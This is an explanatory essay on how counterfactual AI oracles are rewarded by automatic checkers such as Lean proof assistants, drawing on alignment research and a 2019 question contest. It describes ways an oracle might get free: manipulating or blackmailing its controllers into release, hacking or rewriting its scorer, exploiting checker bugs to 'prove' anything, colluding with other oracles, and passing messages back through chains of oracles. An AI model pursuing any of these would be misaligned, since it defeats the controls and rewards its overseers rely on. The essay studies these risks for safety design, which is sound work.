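# Scoring an Oracle's Answers by Machine: Proof Checkers, Game Play and Other Checkable Outputs

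## Why an unread answer needs an automatic score

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions, and people decide what to do with those answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this arrangement as a way to use a machine more intelligent than its makers without letting it act, and found that even this narrow role raises considerable difficulties. A later proposal, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system only when no human reads its answer. No human can then grade the answer, so a machine has to. For some questions, the machine can be a checker, a program that scores an answer to a question without human judgement. For example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, or score a chess program by playing it against another one.

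### How an answer can manipulate its reader

Even if a dangerous system is perfectly sealed off except for one output channel, its answers can still affect the world, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might use bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence to talk its controllers into giving it more control, or it might answer a run of innocent questions in ways that eventually lead to its release. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle, another played the supervisor, and the oracle player got out surprisingly often. This evidence is thin because both players were human, and Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. They therefore assume the worst. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the round, but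 at least one, labelled *e*, lets the oracle escape and gain the highest possible reward, so a system that maximises reward will pick *e*.

An oracle can also manipulate people without planning to escape. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider an oracle that forecasts a share price one week ahead. Anyone who knows the forecast will trade on it, which moves the price. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and bankrupt it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy does better with predictions that make themselves true, so it has an incentive to shape events, but only in the sense that some answers earn more reward than others because of what readers do with them. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) observes that someone who asks about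 future risks hopes instead for a self-defeating prophecy, a warning that leads people to prevent the disaster. Because the disaster then never happens, a plain accuracy reward would penalise the oracle for the warning.

### The 2017 design, step by step

One crude remedy is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate its readers, but it also has no reason to be right, so its answers are worthless. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the shutdown but add rare occasions on which a correct answer is rewarded. Each round, or episode, consists of one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle has no further stake in the outcome.

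1. People put a question to the oracle, and the oracle produces its answer.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event takes place. The probability is small and known in advance, but the oracle cannot tell beforehand which way the device will fall.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, no human ever sees the answer. It goes to an automatic scorer, which works out how good it was and pays the reward accordingly.

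The whole arrangement fits into one line:

$$R' = I_E R$$

Here $E$ is the erasure event, and its indicator $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. $R$ is the score that the automatic system assigns to the answer, and $R'$ is the reward that the oracle actually receives. If erasure has probability $p$, the expected reward of any answer is $p$ times its expected score in an erasure, because the reward is always zero when the answer is read. Lowering $p$ reduces every answer's expected reward in the same proportion, so the best answer stays the same as long as $p$ is above zero. The oracle also no longer has a reason to choose the escape output *e*, because in a read episode it takes effect after the reward has been set to zero, and in an erased episode nobody reads it.

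The scheme depends on the oracle not knowing, when it answers, whether anyone will read the answer. If it could recognise an episode in which the answer would be read, it would know that the answer could earn no reward, and it would have no reason to answer well. Since it has to give a single answer for both cases, people read the answer that would have scored best had they never seen it. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) puts this in machine learning terms, where an erasure means that the current episode has become a training example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a closely related scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which people label a random subset of cases, chosen only after the learning system has handled them. If the system cannot predict the choice, the cases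 it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases in which people use it.

Everitt and colleagues reach the same result with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. In a read episode, no arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward is always zero. In an erased episode, no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, because nobody reads the answer. So whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it has no way to do so. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and colleagues (2019) draw two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer, and make the reward depend only on the second. Conclusions drawn from these diagrams depend on the arrows being correct. The diagrams also assume a perfectly rational agent that reasons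 about causes and effects in the ordinary way, an assumption that *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* lists among its limitations.

A trusted person cannot do the scoring in step 4, because that person would have to read the answer. The oracle's entire reward would then depend on one human's reaction to its text, which is what the design is meant to avoid. A program must do the scoring instead, and it too must resist manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke state this as a condition of their safety argument but do not show how to meet it.

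The researcher Alex Turner questioned that condition in a comment on Wei Dai's post. He wrote that the score comes from a physical system, and that making this system very hard to hack has the same problem as building a very strong box, because the AI inside is still searching for ways to do harm. Wei Dai replied that the danger seems much smaller if the scorer only holds the answer in a memory buffer and measures its distance from a label that other people produced independently. But he also added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind about its original claim that these precautions make reward hacking impossible. His reply still supports the weaker claim that a simple scorer offers less to attack than a complicated one, and far less than a person does.

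### What the oracle's answer describes

Armstrong and O'Rourke had forecasts in mind. Suppose the question asks for some quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle answers with a number $o$. A common score is $-(F - o)^2$, the squared error with a minus sign. Its expected value is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(F) - (\mathbb{E}(F) - o)^2$$

and the oracle can influence only the second term, which is best when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best by reporting what it really expects. Multiply the score by $I_E$ and only the erased episodes count, so the best answer becomes $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect given that nobody reads the forecast. The forecast cannot move that value, since in those episodes it has no audience.

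To illustrate the difference, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number $i$ earns $26 - i$, so company 20 earns 6. Publication changes the outcome. A company whose forecast is public earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast, and a published forecast of 6 for company 20 therefore yields 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. (A forecast of 10.5 would come out exactly right, and that is where a reward for accuracy on published forecasts would push the network.)

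The network learned only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error on those went to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it kept predicting what each company would have earned if no forecast had been published. Under the experiment's rules, even a perfectly trained network underestimates each published result by 30% of the company's undisturbed profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often. This error follows from the design, which gives readers an accurate forecast of a world in which they never received it. The experiment does not test deliberate manipulation, since a network this small cannot plan and none of its outputs led to an escape. The argument that the design prevents manipulation rests on the analysis of the reward.

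If people ask an oracle whether a medical treatment will work, they must still test the treatment when the answer is erased, or the scorer has no outcome to compare with the answer. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then describe a world influenced by the second oracle's answer, which is what the design is meant to prevent. Holtman proposes a variant in which erasures occur only inside the system's planning model, but he notes that the learning component must then predict how people respond to a blank screen without the observations that real erasures supply.

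### The 2019 contest and three sources for a score

In *Contest*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong (2019) offered 1,000 dollars for good questions to ask an oracle, with entries open until 31 August of that year. He invited questions for the counterfactual oracle and for the low-bandwidth oracle, a second design from the 2017 paper. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no". People always read its answer, so its safety depends on the list containing nothing that could do much harm.

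After the first entries came in, Armstrong also required each entrant to say how long an episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome by its end. For the counterfactual oracle, this amounts to asking where the score comes from when nobody reads the answer. The entries in *Contest* contain three different replies.

The most familiar way to score an unread answer is to wait for a later fact. In Armstrong's sample entry, the oracle predicts Google's share price a month ahead and is scored by squared error. If an erasure occurs, the programmers ask no oracle the same question for a month. Another entrant proposed giving the oracle a list of open questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and rewarding it with the points it would have earned there by a set date. Such scores are objective, but they arrive only when the facts do. Wei Dai describes a case where a hostile agent gains control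 of the reward signal before then. An oracle that foresees this would do best by writing whatever that agent will reward. As in the example of the 26 companies, forecasts also describe a world without the forecast, which limits their use.

A score can also come from comparing the oracle's answer with one that humans produce independently. Wei Dai suggested asking the oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. When an erasure happens, the forum's members write their posts as usual, and a machine-learning model measures how closely the oracle's text resembles the posts that readers ranked highest. The benefit is that people get something like what they would have written anyway, but sooner. Wei Dai pointed out that the oracle might produce text that attacks the similarity model, which would require using a cruder measure of similarity. Another participant,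 who applied the same method to an expert's essay on the economic importance of coffee, noted that it achieves only human-level performance.

The commenter cousin_it raised a more troubling objection. In the world where the oracle stays silent, a hostile AI may arise and write the text that the oracle is predicting, and people in the present would then read its message. If many oracles have overlapping time ranges, such messages could travel backwards one step at a time from decades ahead. Later discussion produced a partial defence, which is to stop using oracles after any erasure for a period as long as their prediction range. This prevents messages from passing back through a chain of oracles, but a hostile AI that arises within one oracle's range could still send a message to the present.

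The remaining option is to run a checker on the answer itself. James Giammona entered two proposals of this sort. In one, the oracle writes a proof of an important theorem for a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that can check every step of a proof written in its language. In the other, it writes a game-playing program that has to beat a specified opponent. The checker doesn't compare the answer with a later fact or a human answer, so the score can arrive as soon as the computation finishes, and there is no future text that a hostile AI could have written. Human ability doesn't limit what can be scored, since a program can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found. A valid proof also stays valid whoever reads it, whereas a company's profit may change when investors read a forecast of it. This raises the question of whether such answers need to be erased at all.

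A checker can score only questions for which someone can write down, in advance and in code, what counts as a good answer, which rules out questions like "which research project should we fund?" Armstrong seems to have given more weight to breadth of use when he announced the prizes in June 2020. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it report what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves, and Wei Dai won the 350 dollars in that category for proposals of this kind. Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize, for an idea about predicting crime, with William_S, who wanted the oracle to criticise plans for building safe AI. The chain of messages won cousin_it half of the 300 dollars set aside for promising ideas that did not quite work.

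Giammona did not win a prize. His proof proposal assumed that somebody had already put all of current mathematics into a form that a proof assistant could use, which nobody had done by 2019.

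## Turning a check into a reward

When a checker supplies the score, the reward rule from 2017 needs only one change. Let $q$ be the question and $a$ the oracle's answer, and let $V(q,a)$ equal 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. For a mathematical proof, $q$ is a theorem in the language of a proof assistant, $a$ is the text of the proof, and $V$ is a run of the software. The oracle then receives

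$$R' = I_E V(q,a)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, as before. In his contest entry, Giammona wrote the rule as a loss, which is 0 if the software validates the proof and 1 if it does not. This ranks answers in the same order. Under either version, the oracle does best to give the answer that is most likely to pass.

People must choose $V$ before the oracle begins and make sure that $V$ always finishes, because a checker could run forever on some answers. A time limit solves this if an answer counts as a failure when its check runs over the limit. One entry in *Contest* asked for a short program to reproduce a given string, and it included such a limit.

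### One episode, step by step

Suppose mathematicians want a proof of a theorem. They write the theorem in the proof assistant's language and give it to the oracle, which writes its proof into a sealed memory buffer. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down without a reward before they open the buffer. They can then run the checker before anyone reads the proof, and discard the proof if it fails. The result doesn't affect the oracle's reward, which is already zero. Operators can't screen a forecast this way, because the facts that would show it to be wrong don't exist yet.

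In an erasure, only the checker reads the proof in the buffer before the operators delete it. The operators may still see the score. From a score of 1, they would learn that the theorem has a proof, but not how the proof goes.

### When silence pays

Under this rule the oracle has no reason to stay silent. A failed guess earns zero and so does no answer at all, which makes a guess worthwhile if it has any chance of passing. Operators who want fewer bad answers can charge for them. Let a pass earn +1, silence 0 and a failure $-c$. An answer with probability $s$ of passing then has an expected reward of

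$$s - c(1 - s)$$

which is above zero only if $s > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 0$ the oracle always answers. With $c = 1$ it needs a better than even chance, and with $c = 9$ a chance above 0.9. Erasure multiplies all three payoffs by the same probability, so the threshold stays where it is.

An earthquake-prediction entry in *Contest* used the same arithmetic. It proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a given time. For a probability threshold $t$, a correct "yes" earns $1/t - 1$, a wrong "yes" earns $-1$, and a "no" earns nothing, so the oracle says "yes" only if it puts the chance above $t$. People who want to be warned whenever the chance is above 10% would set the rewards at 9 for a correct warning and $-1$ for a false alarm.

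The same entrant also proposed a reward for proofs: +1 for a correct proof, 0 if the oracle runs out of time, and minus infinity for a false proof. If the oracle sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that its proof will fail, perhaps because a stray particle might flip a bit in the checker's memory, silence is the better choice, since a trillionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. The entrant argued that very small and thoroughly verified proof checkers exist, but the doubt would have to be exactly zero, and an oracle that never rules anything out completely would never answer. If there were also a tiny chance that the system would mistake silence for a false proof, silence would be worth minus infinity too, and the rule could not rank one option above the other. A finite penalty avoids these problems. With $c = 999{,}999$, the oracle needs a chance of passing above 0.999999, which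 is strict but achievable.

If the operators run the checker before they read anything, a failed answer wastes only some computing time, and a penalty of $c = 0$ is usually enough. A penalty makes more sense when each check takes a lot of resources. With a penalty, people can also learn from the oracle's silence that it thought its chances were poor.

### Whether erasure is still needed

Erasure keeps readers from changing the fact that decides the score. If $V$ depends only on $q$ and $a$, they have no such fact to change, so the operators can settle the score first and publish afterwards:

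1. The oracle writes its answer into the buffer, where no person can read it.
2. The checker, which has access to nothing except $q$ and $a$, computes $V(q,a)$.
3. The reward system pays the oracle and records the payment for good, and the operators shut the oracle down.
4. People read the answer if it passed.

The reward is now $V(q,a)$ in every episode. A proof that would also persuade its readers to do something earns no more than one that wouldn't, because people read it only after the reward is set. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats an erasure as selecting an episode for training. In those terms, this procedure selects every episode, which under the 2017 rules would have meant that nobody ever read an answer.

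Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the same order for one special case. Suppose people trust a low-bandwidth oracle with messages of at most 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they run both before scoring either, the oracles might collude and give halves that are dangerous only when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if people can verify each half by itself, because they can then run, reward and terminate the first oracle before starting the second.

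With a checker, the operators can also ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, which is otherwise banned. A proof's validity does not depend on whether another oracle proves the same theorem, so they can ask as many oracles as they like.

### What scoring before release depends on

This argument works only if the checker is isolated, nobody can alter the reward later, and the oracle has no stake in later episodes. Isolation fails if the checker downloads a library during the check, or if an answer can take over the computer that checks it, because the score then depends on more than $q$ and $a$. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked whether an oracle's best move might be to modify the scoring machine so that it always agreed with the oracle's output. The participant added that humans could not notice, because they had promised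 not to look. This second point is a serious objection to erasure, which hides from people exactly those answers that earn rewards. The objection is much weaker if scoring comes first, since people can then examine every rewarded answer after the episode and look for proofs that exploit a bug.

If readers later find a flaw in the checker, they should repair it for future questions and leave the old reward alone. Otherwise the reward would depend on what readers thought of the answer, and the oracle would again have a reason to influence them. One entry in *Contest* made this mistake by promising that people would reward the oracle long afterwards, once they were too powerful for it to harm, if its advice had been extremely useful. The reply in the thread cited the contest's rule that an oracle must receive its reward by the end of the episode, which is easy to follow with a checker.

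The condition about later episodes is harder to guarantee. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that an intelligent oracle would realise that a nearly identical copy of itself will soon face a similar question. If it wants the copy to do well too, it still has a reason to escape. Another participant replied that this depends on the oracle's decision theory. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action itself brings about, an oracle has no automatic concern for its successors. Some rival theories have an agent choose as if it were also choosing for its copies, which could lead the oracle to cooperate with them. Erasure has the same problem, because people read most answers under that design too, and any of those answers could be an attempt to make later questions easier. Both designs therefore need an oracle that cares about only a single episode.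 Whether training produces such an oracle is a separate question.

### Where erasure keeps its use

Erasure still serves its original purpose when a score depends on outside events that readers could influence. It also guards against a worse outcome than a false forecast of bankruptcy. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle that accounts for the effects of its predictions may have an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. An oracle scored by a proof checker gains nothing from a more predictable world.

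Erasure can also save time when a check is slow. James Miller, another contest entrant, proposed asking the oracle for a program that takes one minute to estimate how well a machine learning system will perform after a month of training. Scoring the estimate requires the full month of training. Because this is a computation, the operators could in principle withhold every answer for a month and score it before release, but 10,000 such checks would occupy one computer for more than 800 years. If each answer instead has a 1% chance of erasure, people can read about 99% of the answers immediately, and the roughly 100 checks that remain would occupy one computer for about eight years.

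Sometimes people can avoid the wait by doing the slow part before they ask the question. Miller's other checker-scored entry, for example, asks for a program that predicts how long 100 mice with cancer survived under various treatments. Researchers had treated the mice five years earlier, so the checker only has to compare the program's estimates with the old records, which the operators must keep from the oracle. The training runs in the first proposal could also take place in advance, if the operators keep the results secret.

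Some checks are risky. In one *Contest* entry, an oracle receives the design of a second oracle and has to find a question that makes the second one behave badly. The operators score the answer by asking the second oracle that question, so a correct answer triggers the bad behaviour. Checking fewer answers reduces the number of such incidents, and erasure then serves as a way of sampling which answers to check. Operators have to weigh the risk of each test against what they learn from it.

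### How many scores the oracle gets

Rare erasures leave a learning system with little to learn from. If people ask 10,000 questions and erase 1% of the answers, the oracle gets about 100 scores, compared with 10,000 if they score every answer before releasing it. The difference matters most for hard questions. Suppose a beginner's proofs pass 1% of the time. A set of 100 scores will include one success on average, with a 37% chance of none, while 10,000 scores will include about 100 successes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with the 26 companies does not show this problem, because their graph of the network's progress counts only erased episodes. At an erasure rate of 1%, 500 erased episodes would take about 50,000 questions.

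The zeros from read episodes can make learning harder still. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worried that a system that learns from its whole history of questions, answers and rewards would see a reward of zero nearly every time, however good its answer was, and might never learn the right thing. Another asked why the operators should not simply skip the learning step in those episodes. The first agreed that this would work, but had the impression that Armstrong expected the zeros to slow learning at worst.

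Armstrong seems to be right in principle, if that was his view. With erasure at 1%, a correct proof earns 0.01 on average and a false one earns nothing, so the correct proof still has the higher average reward. But the system has to detect a difference a hundred times smaller than if it learned only from real scores. Nothing is lost by skipping the uninformative episodes, and there are no such episodes if every answer is scored before release.

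Slow learning also means that people spend longer reading the work of a poorly trained oracle. One participant in the same discussion suggested that an oracle trying answers at random might hit on a message that persuades its readers to release it. Another thought the chance infinitesimal as long as nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages. That seems plausible for random text, and in any case a checker lets the operators withhold failed answers, so almost none of the random text would reach a reader.

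### A lottery in place of a direct check

Maria Shakhova submitted a scheme that keeps the oracle's answer from the checker. The question has an $n$-bit answer, and people can tell whether a given text is correct, but they fear that certain texts would persuade them to release the oracle. In an erasure, they draw an $n$-bit text at random and check that instead. A computer then compares it with the oracle's text. The oracle earns 1 if the random text is correct and the two match, and 0 otherwise.

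Shakhova allows for the possibility that the random text itself causes an escape, which gives the oracle the maximum reward of 1 whatever it wrote. If this has probability $r$, the oracle's expected reward in an erasure is

$$2^{-n} + r \quad \text{for a correct text,} \qquad r \quad \text{for any other text.}$$

Writing an escape message brings no advantage, because only the random draw can trigger one. A correct text is always best, but only by $2^{-n}$, which is one in 1,048,576 for a 20-bit answer. If erasures happen in 1% of episodes, even an oracle that always answered correctly would earn a reward for a match only once in about 105 million questions. A page of text is thousands of bits long, so in practice the oracle would never earn the reward for an answer of that length.

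A perfect maximiser would still choose the correct text, even for a tiny advantage. But other incentives could easily outweigh one this small. If a persuasive text had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a reader to raise the oracle's reward to 1, that chance would be worth about ten times as much as being right on a 20-bit question, even before accounting for the rarity of erasures.

The scheme has another weakness, which Shakhova herself pointed out. Some wrong texts may be harmless to the box yet lead people to mark them as correct. The oracle will write one of these if it does not know the real answer, or if people accept the wrong text more reliably than the right one. The lottery removes the incentive to take over the scoring process, but not the incentive to deceive the people doing the scoring, because the oracle earns the same $2^{-n}$ for any text they would accept. An isolated program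 that checks the answer directly also leaves an incentive to write wrong answers that pass the check, but it gives the oracle an incentive to be correct that is $2^n$ times as strong.

An entrant named Sandfort used a similar lottery in *Contest* to turn a low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. The oracle picks an answer $o$ from a list of $N$ permitted answers. In an erasure, the operators pick an answer $l$ from the same list at random, act on it and work out its score $R(l)$. The oracle receives $R(l)$ if $o = l$ and minus infinity if not. Taken literally, this fails for the same reason as the infinite penalty for false proofs. With more than one answer on the list, every choice risks a mismatch, so every choice has an expected reward of minus infinity. The repair is to pay some fixed, finite amount $m$ for a mismatch, which gives an expected reward in an erasure of

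$$\frac{R(o)}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,m$$

The second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle again does best by choosing the one with the highest score. Its incentive shrinks by a factor of $N$, which is acceptable when the list is short. With 32 answers (5 bits), one erasure in 32 produces a match.

Because people rarely have to work out a score, they can question many converted oracles in a row and combine the answers. Sandfort did not claim that the converted oracle was safer than the original. In Sandfort's example, each oracle adds a piece of advice on building a better processor. When the first erasure happens, the operators stop, try to build a processor from the advice so far and measure how well it performs. Twenty oracles with 5 bits each would produce 100 bits of advice, and with a 1% chance of erasure for each oracle, the chain has an 82% chance of getting that far. No oracle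 has a reason to help a later one, because only the oracle at which the chain stops can earn a score. This again assumes that each oracle cares only about its own episode.

Sandfort called the combined advice much safer than an answer of the same length from a single oracle. That comparison is fair when the only way to test the advice is to build the processor. If a program can score each piece of advice as it arrives, the operators need neither the lottery nor the erasure, and they can reward and shut down one oracle before they start the next. Proofs cannot always be scored in pieces, because a proof assistant can confirm that the steps written so far are valid but not that they will lead to the theorem.

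## How a proof checker scores an answer, and where it fails

A proof assistant must check whether the oracle's proof establishes the theorem that people wrote down. Giammona thought Lean was the most promising software for this, and both mathematicians and AI companies now use it heavily. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the organisation Lean FRO develops it today.

### A short theorem, from statement to acceptance

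A formal statement is a theorem written in the proof assistant's language. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are any two claims, and someone wants to show that if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds as well. In Lean, the statement and its proof take two lines:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces the two claims, gives the name `h` to the assumption that both hold, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. The symbol ∧ means "and". The second line is the proof term, an expression that builds a proof of the conclusion from the assumptions. `h.right` is a proof of $q$, `h.left` is a proof of $p$, and `And.intro` joins two proofs, in the order given, into a proof of an "and" claim.

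Every expression in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the claim it proves. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the conclusion. Here the term has the type `q ∧ p`, which matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts it and the score is 1.

Now suppose the oracle forgets to swap the two parts:

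```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.left h.right
```

Lean needs a proof of $q$ in the first position but finds a proof of $p$. It reports a mismatch, and the score is 0, even though the theorem is true and the slip is tiny. (In practice, another part of Lean notices this mistake before the term reaches the kernel, but the kernel would reject it too.)

People rarely write long proofs as terms. They write commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction on n", and Lean turns the commands into a term. A tactic can be complicated and full of bugs, and so can the AI that chose it, but the kernel still checks the resulting term. People therefore have to trust the kernel and the software that gives it the statement and reports the result, but not the oracle or the tactics.

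### Why checking is cheap when finding is hard

Each step of a formal proof follows a fixed rule, so the kernel's work grows roughly with the length of the proof, although a single step that contains a long calculation can take much longer. The work of finding a proof grows far faster. If a prover has 20 plausible tactics at each point and the proof takes 30 steps, there are $20^{30}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{39}$. Checking one of them takes 30 steps. A good prover avoids most of the bad sequences, but none is guaranteed to succeed. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

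A case from September 2026 gives some idea of how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check it. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Most of those 17 hours probably went into writing the Lean version rather than checking it.

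### Giammona's proposal

Giammona suggested in his *Contest* entry that the theorem be one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The loss would be 0 or 1, depending on whether the software validated the proof. He added that the scorer could choose at random among several theorem provers.

Giammona was not very worried about what such a proof would lead people to do. Mathematicians are already trying to prove these theorems and may eventually succeed, so he thought the main risk was faster progress on whatever the proofs make possible. That is reasonable for a theorem most experts already believe, but less reassuring when the answer is a surprise. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s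 approach to mathematics does not add up* describes implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof is right, people may start looking for algorithms they had thought impossible.

He named two weaknesses in his proposal. The oracle might write proofs that humans cannot interpret, and it might exploit bugs in theorem provers. He thought an ensemble of provers might help with the bugs, but he offered no remedy for unreadable proofs.

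The worry about readability was justified, even for AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical English. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects reactions to a large set of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems. Proof terms are harder to read than any of these papers. Giammona's loss doesn't address this, because it gives an obscure proof the same score as a clear one. Mathematicians who can't follow an accepted proof can still rely on the theorem, but they learn little about why it is true.

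### AlphaProof

Training a model on scores from a checker goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An early success with proofs was AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of problems in the resulting training set at 80 million.
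2. A second model, the solver, searches for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement, one tactic at a time. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, its reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.
3. Every verified proof becomes training material for the solver, which can then attempt harder problems.

Mistakes in the translation do little harm to this process. If the first model garbles a problem, the solver can still practise by proving or disproving the garbled version. The score is correct for the statement as written, which is all the solver needs in order to learn. People who question an oracle, however, need a proof of the theorem they had in mind.

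For its hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the competition. It generated variations of each problem, proved as many as it could, and learned from those proofs until it found a full solution.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with human contestants favors the machines, because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The developers published their method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), they noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

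Other developers gave their models more to learn from than a 0 or a 1. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes ProofNet++, which sends error messages from the proof assistants Lean or HOL Light back to the language model so it can correct itself. Kimina-Prover mixes reasoning in ordinary language with fragments of Lean code.

### The provers of 2026

By 2026, provers had moved on from school competitions to research mathematics. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* ranks systems on hard theorems, most of which already have a published proof in ordinary language. In late November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264 problems solved. These include the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which Wang and Zahl had already proved, and Milnor's exotic sphere, a discovery about seven-dimensional shapes. Turning a known proof into Lean is easier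 than discovering one, but it used to take specialists years for theorems of this size. According to Lean FRO's history of Lean, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

OpenAI's releases in the same year concern problems that nobody had solved. They differ in how much of the work a computer can check.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question, by its own account, had seen no progress for at least a decade. All ten came with Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). The Navier–Stokes solution followed on 8 September, also with a Lean proof. It comes close to what Giammona asked for in 2019, a machine-written and machine-checked solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, although OpenAI's model was not an oracle in his sense and no erasure was involved.

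The largest release came on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the failures too.

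About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of those might contain errors. One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. Sutherland, whose concern is with the results that lack a Lean proof, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

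One manuscript in the October collection claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which would be a large step towards the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the level of verification varies between results and that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims.

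Later in October, OpenAI said its model had also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Outsiders therefore can't check the proof, either by reading it or by machine.

All this is good evidence that a proof checker can score answers at the frontier of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about training, because the October manuscripts came from an evaluation of a finished model, and a model's good performance does not show which rewards produced it.

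*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says AlphaProof's verified proofs are as reliable as the axioms of mathematics. That is only true if the checker has no exploitable bug, the proof has no gaps or unapproved axioms, and the formal statement means what its authors intended.

### Bugs in the checker

In the logic that mathematicians use, every statement follows from a contradiction. If an oracle finds a bug in the kernel that lets it prove one contradiction, it can therefore "prove" any theorem people ask about and collect the full reward each time.

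The software around the kernel can fail too. One program reads the formal statement, another loads the library of earlier theorems, and a script converts the kernel's result into a reward. Lean's developers can keep the kernel small and inspect it closely, but this does not prevent a faulty script from recording a 1 when the kernel has rejected the proof.

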